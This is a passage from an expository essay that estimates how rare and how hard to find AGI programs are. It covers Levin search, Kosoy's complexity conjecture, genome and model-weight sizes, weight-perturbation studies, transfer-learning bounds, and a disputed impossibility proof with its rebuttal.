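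So if there is a ten-million-bit AGI program that can justify its actions in this way, a far shorter program does about as well. But Hutter points out that a program might act well without being able to prove a good estimate of its reward, and the result doesn't cover such programs. The programs also have to continue plans that other programs began.

Like the cut-down AIXI, AIXItl can't run in practice. It needs on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps for each action and $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps to check the proofs. The proof check is the larger problem because $l_P$ is normally much larger than $l$. Hutter says a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments. AIXItl therefore suggests that $L$ is small for AGI programs with unlimited time, but it gives almost no evidence about $L$ under a realistic time limit.

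### What it costs to search for a program

Levin complexity, used in the anytime intelligence test, is a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. It also measures how much computing time a search for the program takes. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes Levin's method, which runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time. A 20-bit program that would solve the problem in one second on its own therefore takes about a million seconds.

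*How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) explains that the search finds and checks every candidate with a Levin complexity of up to $k$ in about $2^k$ steps. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), an older paper by Levin, says that no other method is faster by more than a constant factor. But the constant can be enormous, and *Algorithmic Information Theory* says this is why nobody can use the method in its basic form.

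A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second completes about $2^{91}$ steps in a century. In that time, Levin search could find an AGI program only if one had a Levin complexity of about 91 bits or less, which would limit its code to at most 11 characters. If the shortest AGI program is 10,000 bits long, Levin search has no realistic chance of finding one.

The search time also depends on the language. In the AGI-rich language the search succeeds almost immediately, and in the AGI-poor language with $m = 100$ it takes $2^{100}$ times as long as in $V$. Levin similarly says that each bit the machine wastes doubles the search time, so an efficient search needs a very "pure" machine. He suspects that human brains contain one, because people largely agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, but calls this just a feeling.

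### Kosoy's argument from computational complexity

In 2015, Kosoy, posting as Squark, argued in *Computation complexity of AGI design* that AGI programs probably have such a high Levin complexity that nobody can design one from scratch. She started from resemblances between AGI and NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but which have no known fast general method. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

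An AGI would likewise be a "magic wand", because people could solve any problem by giving it to the AGI. Universal prediction with a time limit of $T$ steps per hypothesis takes on the order of $T \cdot 2^T$ steps, but would be feasible for a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. Kosoy conjectured that the time needed to find the most intelligent program of a given length grows exponentially with that length. She presented the resemblances as suggestive, not as a proof.

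Evolution produced human intelligence with limited resources, which seems to refute the conjecture. Kosoy replied that this may be a selection effect. In an infinite universe, intelligence would evolve somewhere even if that were extremely improbable, and anyone asking about it would live where it had evolved. Our existence would then be no evidence that evolution was likely to produce intelligence.

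If life has to pass through several very improbable steps in a limited time, those steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over that time. This conflicts with the idea that the crucial step came recently, between apes and humans. Kosoy therefore proposed that intelligence has two modules. The hard module contains most of the complexity and appeared by luck in an ape-like ancestor. Natural selection then quickly improved an easy module that works with it. On this view, people could build a superhuman intelligence only by copying the hard module from the brain and improving the easy one. She later added that her treatment of selection effects was "unforgivably oversimplified".

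Commenters raised several objections:

- **Limits and real sizes.** A problem can become exponentially harder with size and still be manageable at the size that matters. Kosoy agreed that human-level AGI might be feasible even if her conjecture is true.
- **Good enough solutions.** Simple methods often find good solutions to NP-complete problems, and an AGI program need not be the best program of its length.
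- **Start-up time.** A short program could print an "AGI" whose code begins by searching for a real AGI program. Finding an AGI program would then cost little. Kosoy answered that a program with such a long start-up doesn't count as an AGI, which is also true under the step limit used here.
- **Other animals.** Dolphins, octopuses and some birds are fairly intelligent without being closely related to humans.
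- **Growth.** Evolution had to get it right only once, but embryos with a few tens of thousands of genes develop into thinking people all the time.

Intelligent animals such as octopuses are the best evidence against a selection effect, at least up to their level of intelligence. People would be here to ask the question even if octopuses weren't intelligent, so luck in the human lineage can't explain their intelligence. The objection from growth is weaker because it shows that the process is repeatable and might be copied, but Kosoy had already proposed copying the brain.

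AI research since 2015 also counts against Kosoy's conclusion. She listed theorem proving as a creative task at which narrow AI fails. AI systems now prove new theorems, and helped prove Marklund and colleagues' bound. Developers achieved this without copying a module from the brain. If there is a hard module, it covers less than she supposed.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a related argument from critics of AI risk, who claimed that AI can't get far ahead of people because many tasks are computationally hard. In Ramez Naam's version, if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could only design a mind 70% as intelligent as itself.

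Gwern breaks the general argument into premises and rejects most of them. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, while real tasks often need only a good solution in a typical case. For example, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is a standard hard problem, but people have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Hardness results also ignore constant factors, so two systems with the same theoretical limits can differ greatly in what they achieve. A system can also be given more hardware.

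These replies also count against Kosoy's analogies, because her argument requires the typical search for a good AGI program to be hard, not just the worst case. But the tour problem shows only that some problems considered hard are easy in practice, not that designing an AGI is one of them.

### Genomes, training code and weights

A more direct approach is to measure existing systems. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it takes at most 2 bits per letter, or 6.2 billion bits in total. Developers of the strongest AI models don't publish comparable figures, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The largest version has 405 billion weights, usually stored with 16 bits each. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its vocabulary has roughly 128,000 different tokens, so each token takes 17 bits. The table's figure for the training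 code, 10 megabytes including libraries, is a guess. A minimal program that trains a small language model can be about 1,000 lines long.

| Description | Bits | $2^{-\text{bits}}$ | What the length measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 80 million | $10^{-24\text{ million}}$ | a learner that gets its data from outside |
| Human genome | 6.2 billion | $10^{-1.9\text{ billion}}$ | the inherited part of a newborn's learning system |
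| Trained weights | 6.5 trillion | $10^{-2\text{ trillion}}$ | a system that is capable as soon as it starts |
| Training code and data | 265 trillion | $10^{-80\text{ trillion}}$ | a complete recipe for producing the weights |

Each fraction is a lower bound on the share of AGI programs only if the system it describes is an AGI. Llama 3.1 would fall short of most human-level thresholds, so its figures only indicate the scale.

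Which row applies depends on how much the agent can learn during the tests. If every test episode is short and the agent has to perform well from the start, the learning must already be in the program, so the weights are the relevant figure. If an episode can include years of experience or a large library to read, a program that only learns may qualify, and the first two rows apply. The lengths in the first and third rows differ by a factor of about 80,000, so a claim about the share of AGI programs means little unless it states how much the agent may learn during the test.

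The genome's length is only a rough upper bound on the length of the shortest AGI program. A genome does nothing without a cell, so a computer would also need a simulator of the cell's chemistry and a description of the egg. Simulating the growth of a brain molecule by molecule would also take far too long for any realistic time limit. On the other hand, most of the genome has nothing to do with learning. Only about 1.5% of it codes for proteins, and many of those proteins build livers and bones. A program that copied only the brain's way of learning could be much shorter than 6.2 billion bits, but nobody knows how to write it.

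The weights also take up more bits than necessary. Developers often round a trained model's weights to 4 bits each with little loss in performance, which would reduce 6.5 trillion bits to 1.6 trillion. Much of the remainder probably stores particular facts, which an agent might look up instead.

The last row is the longest, so it never gives the best bound on $L$. Even compressed to three bits per token, the data would take about 47 trillion bits, more than the weights. But the row is enough to answer Kosoy's question about Levin complexity, because the code and data together are a program that prints the weights. Meta put the training computation at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 85, so even one of the largest computations of its time adds almost nothing to the Levin complexity compared with trillions of bits of data.

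All these figures are upper bounds, so the shortest AGI program that runs fast enough could be many billions of bits long or only a few thousand, though no one has found one that short.

### Random and pretrained networks

A neural network's weights can be treated as a program and its architecture as the programming language. We can then measure how often random weights perform a task. In a 2018 paper, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave a small network random weights ten billion times and found that a few simple functions came up repeatedly. The network reads seven bits and returns one, so there are $2^{128}$ functions it might compute. If all were equally likely, the ten billion draws would almost certainly all be different.

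This bias toward simple functions resembles what Soler-Toscano and colleagues found for small Turing machines, whose most frequent outputs are simple strings. The bias helps explain why networks generalise from examples. But it also makes complicated functions rarer, so it gives no reason to expect an AGI among random weights.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, study random changes to the weights of trained models. They report that versions better at a particular task are very rare near the weights of small models but common near those of large, well-trained ones. Their method samples many random changes, keeps the versions that do best and combines their answers by vote. It is competitive with standard methods of further training.

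*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats part of this with 18 models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each model, it tries 300 random changes to the weights at several sizes, keeps the best 20 and tests those on new questions. The search finds improved versions for 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of the kept versions are still better on the new questions. The paper's explanation is that the region of weights that brings out a skill is wide in some models and narrow in others, and a random change of a given size is likely to land only in a wide region.

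Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduce the gains but doubt that they come from nearby experts. They leave the weights unchanged and add a random bias to the model's scores for possible next tokens. On most reasoning tasks, this works at least as well as changing all the weights. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting. This is a serious problem for the geometric explanation, since similar gains are possible without moving through the space of weights.

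Even if Gan and Isola are right, they measure the density only around one very special point, a pretrained model. That model acts as an interpreter trillions of bits long, and the experts are short additions to it. Suppose a model with 405 billion weights qualified as an AGI, and the last 12 of each weight's 16 bits could take any value without spoiling it. Then at least one in $2^{1.6\text{ trillion}}$ of all weight settings would be an AGI, compared with one in $2^{6.5\text{ trillion}}$ if only one exact setting worked. Developers get the same gain by rounding the weights to 4 bits. The fraction is vastly larger, but random search from scratch would still never find an AGI.

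### Problems that build on one another

Searching step by step can be enormously cheaper than searching all at once. Özkural (2018), in *Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem*, examines how much a learner can save when it solves a sequence of problems and reuses what it has learned. For a single problem whose shortest solution has $K$ bits and runs in time $t$, Levin's method takes at most

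$$2t \cdot 2^{K}.$$

For a later problem in the sequence, $K$ counts only the bits that the earlier solutions don't supply. The bound assumes an ideal way of reusing those solutions, which Özkural leaves unspecified.

Suppose an AGI program has 10,000 bits and is the last of 500 programs, each adding 20 bits to the one before. If a test can identify every intermediate program as progress, the whole search takes about $500 \times 2^{21}$, or a billion, times the running time of a program. Finding all 10,000 bits at once would take $2^{10{,}001}$ times that running time, even though the share of AGI programs is the same in both cases.

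How much this helps depends on where the problems come from, and Özkural compares four models:

- **Random typing.** Each solution is an independent random program of $m$ bits, so earlier problems don't help and each one can take up to $2^{m+1}$ times the running time of its solution.
- **Independent draws.** Program number $k$ is the solution with a probability proportional to $1/k^s$, where $s$ is slightly above 1. Simple solutions are therefore more common.
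- **Shared parts.** Solutions combine parts from a common library, as chromosomes combine genes.
- **Mutation.** Each solution is a small random change to the previous one.

Özkural considers random typing unrealistic because problems in nature are connected. For independent draws with $s = 1.001$, he calculates an average search time of $3.89 \times 10^9$ running times over the first trillion programs and calls this feasible. But at that $s$, only about 3% of the problems have a solution among the first trillion programs. Including the rest makes the average infinite.

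When problems share a library of parts, the bits needed to learn the library are spread over all the problems. A library of 1,024 ten-bit parts takes 10,240 bits, or about one bit per problem over 10,000 problems. But Özkural's estimate counts the choice of parts only once for the whole sequence. If parts must be chosen separately for each solution, a solution with ten parts may need up to 100 more bits every time, and the savings are much smaller.

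Mutation gives the most favourable result when the changes are simple. Özkural's formula gives about 18 bits of new information per step for $s = 1.1$ and about 1,450 for $s = 1.001$, somewhat more than his own figures of 13.8 and 1,008.4. A blind search can handle 18 bits but not 1,450. He suggests that gradient descent could absorb a thousand bits per problem given enough examples. This is plausible because trained models absorb far more.

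None of this shows that a chain of small steps leads to an AGI program. Kosoy's hard module would be a gap in the chain, a large block of code that is useless until complete. Özkural's bounds show how much harder such a gap would make the search, but not whether one exists.

### From "rare" to "hard to build"

The rarity of AGIs among random programs does not show that AGI is hard to build, because the same inference fails in much simpler cases. The LessWrong post *Most Minds are Irrational* counts possible preferences. With $k$ items and a strict preference between each pair, there are $2^{k(k-1)/2}$ sets of preferences. Only $k!$ of them avoid cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which would let a trader drain the agent's money. The share without cycles is 75% for three items, 2.2% for six and about one in ten million for ten.

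With 100 items, around one in $10^{1332}$ sets of preferences is rational in the sense of having no cycles. Such a set is still easy to produce by listing the items in alphabetical order and always preferring the earlier one.

The post makes a similar count for chess. Claude Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each turn of a 40-move game. If one of them is best each time, only about one in $10^{60}$ ways of playing is perfect. Perfect play really is hard to find, unlike alphabetical order, but the count alone doesn't show this difference.

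The post acknowledges that its result depends on which possibilities are counted. If only orderings counted as preferences, all agents would be rational by definition. The post suggests looking at the agents that an optimisation process produces, and notes that chess programs written by a language model trained on chess games would play much better than random ones.

Programmers, evolution and gradient descent don't sample programs uniformly, because each uses information about which programs are good. Programmers use their knowledge to write code they can reason about, and they reuse parts that already work. Evolution tries small changes to organisms that have survived. Gradient descent uses data to calculate which small change to the weights would reduce the error, so it doesn't have to try the others.

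If the share of programs that are AGI is $2^{-6\text{ billion}}$, then by Marklund and colleagues' bound, with the restrictions described earlier, a reliable way of producing AGI programs takes nearly 6 billion bits to describe. That is a lot for a person to type, but it is less than a gigabyte, and a training set for a large model contains tens of thousands of times as much data. The bound concerns only the amount of information needed, so it doesn't show whether the data contain the right information or how long it takes to extract.

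### An attempted proof that learning can't produce AGI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, tried to prove that extracting a human-like program from data about human behaviour takes too long. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and can use any learning method. Her method only has to find, with non-negligible probability, a program of at most $K$ bits that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

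They prove that no method can do this in time that grows no faster than some power of the size of the situations. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings labelled 0 or 1 and promises that either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to decide which is true. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara shows that this problem is intractable.

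If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, she could apply it to the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than chance, the first case would be true, and if repeated attempts failed, the second would be. This would quickly solve an intractable problem, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, however impressive they look.

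Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern. A method that works well on human behaviour could fail on these strings. If the method has to work on every pattern, the theorem is correct, but it then means only that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

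The same proof would also show that no method can learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof therefore can't be specific to human behaviour.

Guerzhoy considers how one might repair the proof. People can follow algorithms, including ciphers whose output no fast method can predict, so perhaps some human behaviour is unlearnable. But people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for such tasks. If the training data include their intermediate steps, or code for the algorithm, the behaviour may no longer be hard to learn. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour exactly and account for learning methods that happen to suit it, as some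 neural networks suit images.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues replace human behaviour with the hardest possible patterns, much as the argument from rarity treats programs as if they were chosen by coin flips instead of written by a programmer. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that some method can learn human behaviour in a reasonable time. Whether any method can depends on the structure of human behaviour, which nobody has described precisely enough for a proof either way.
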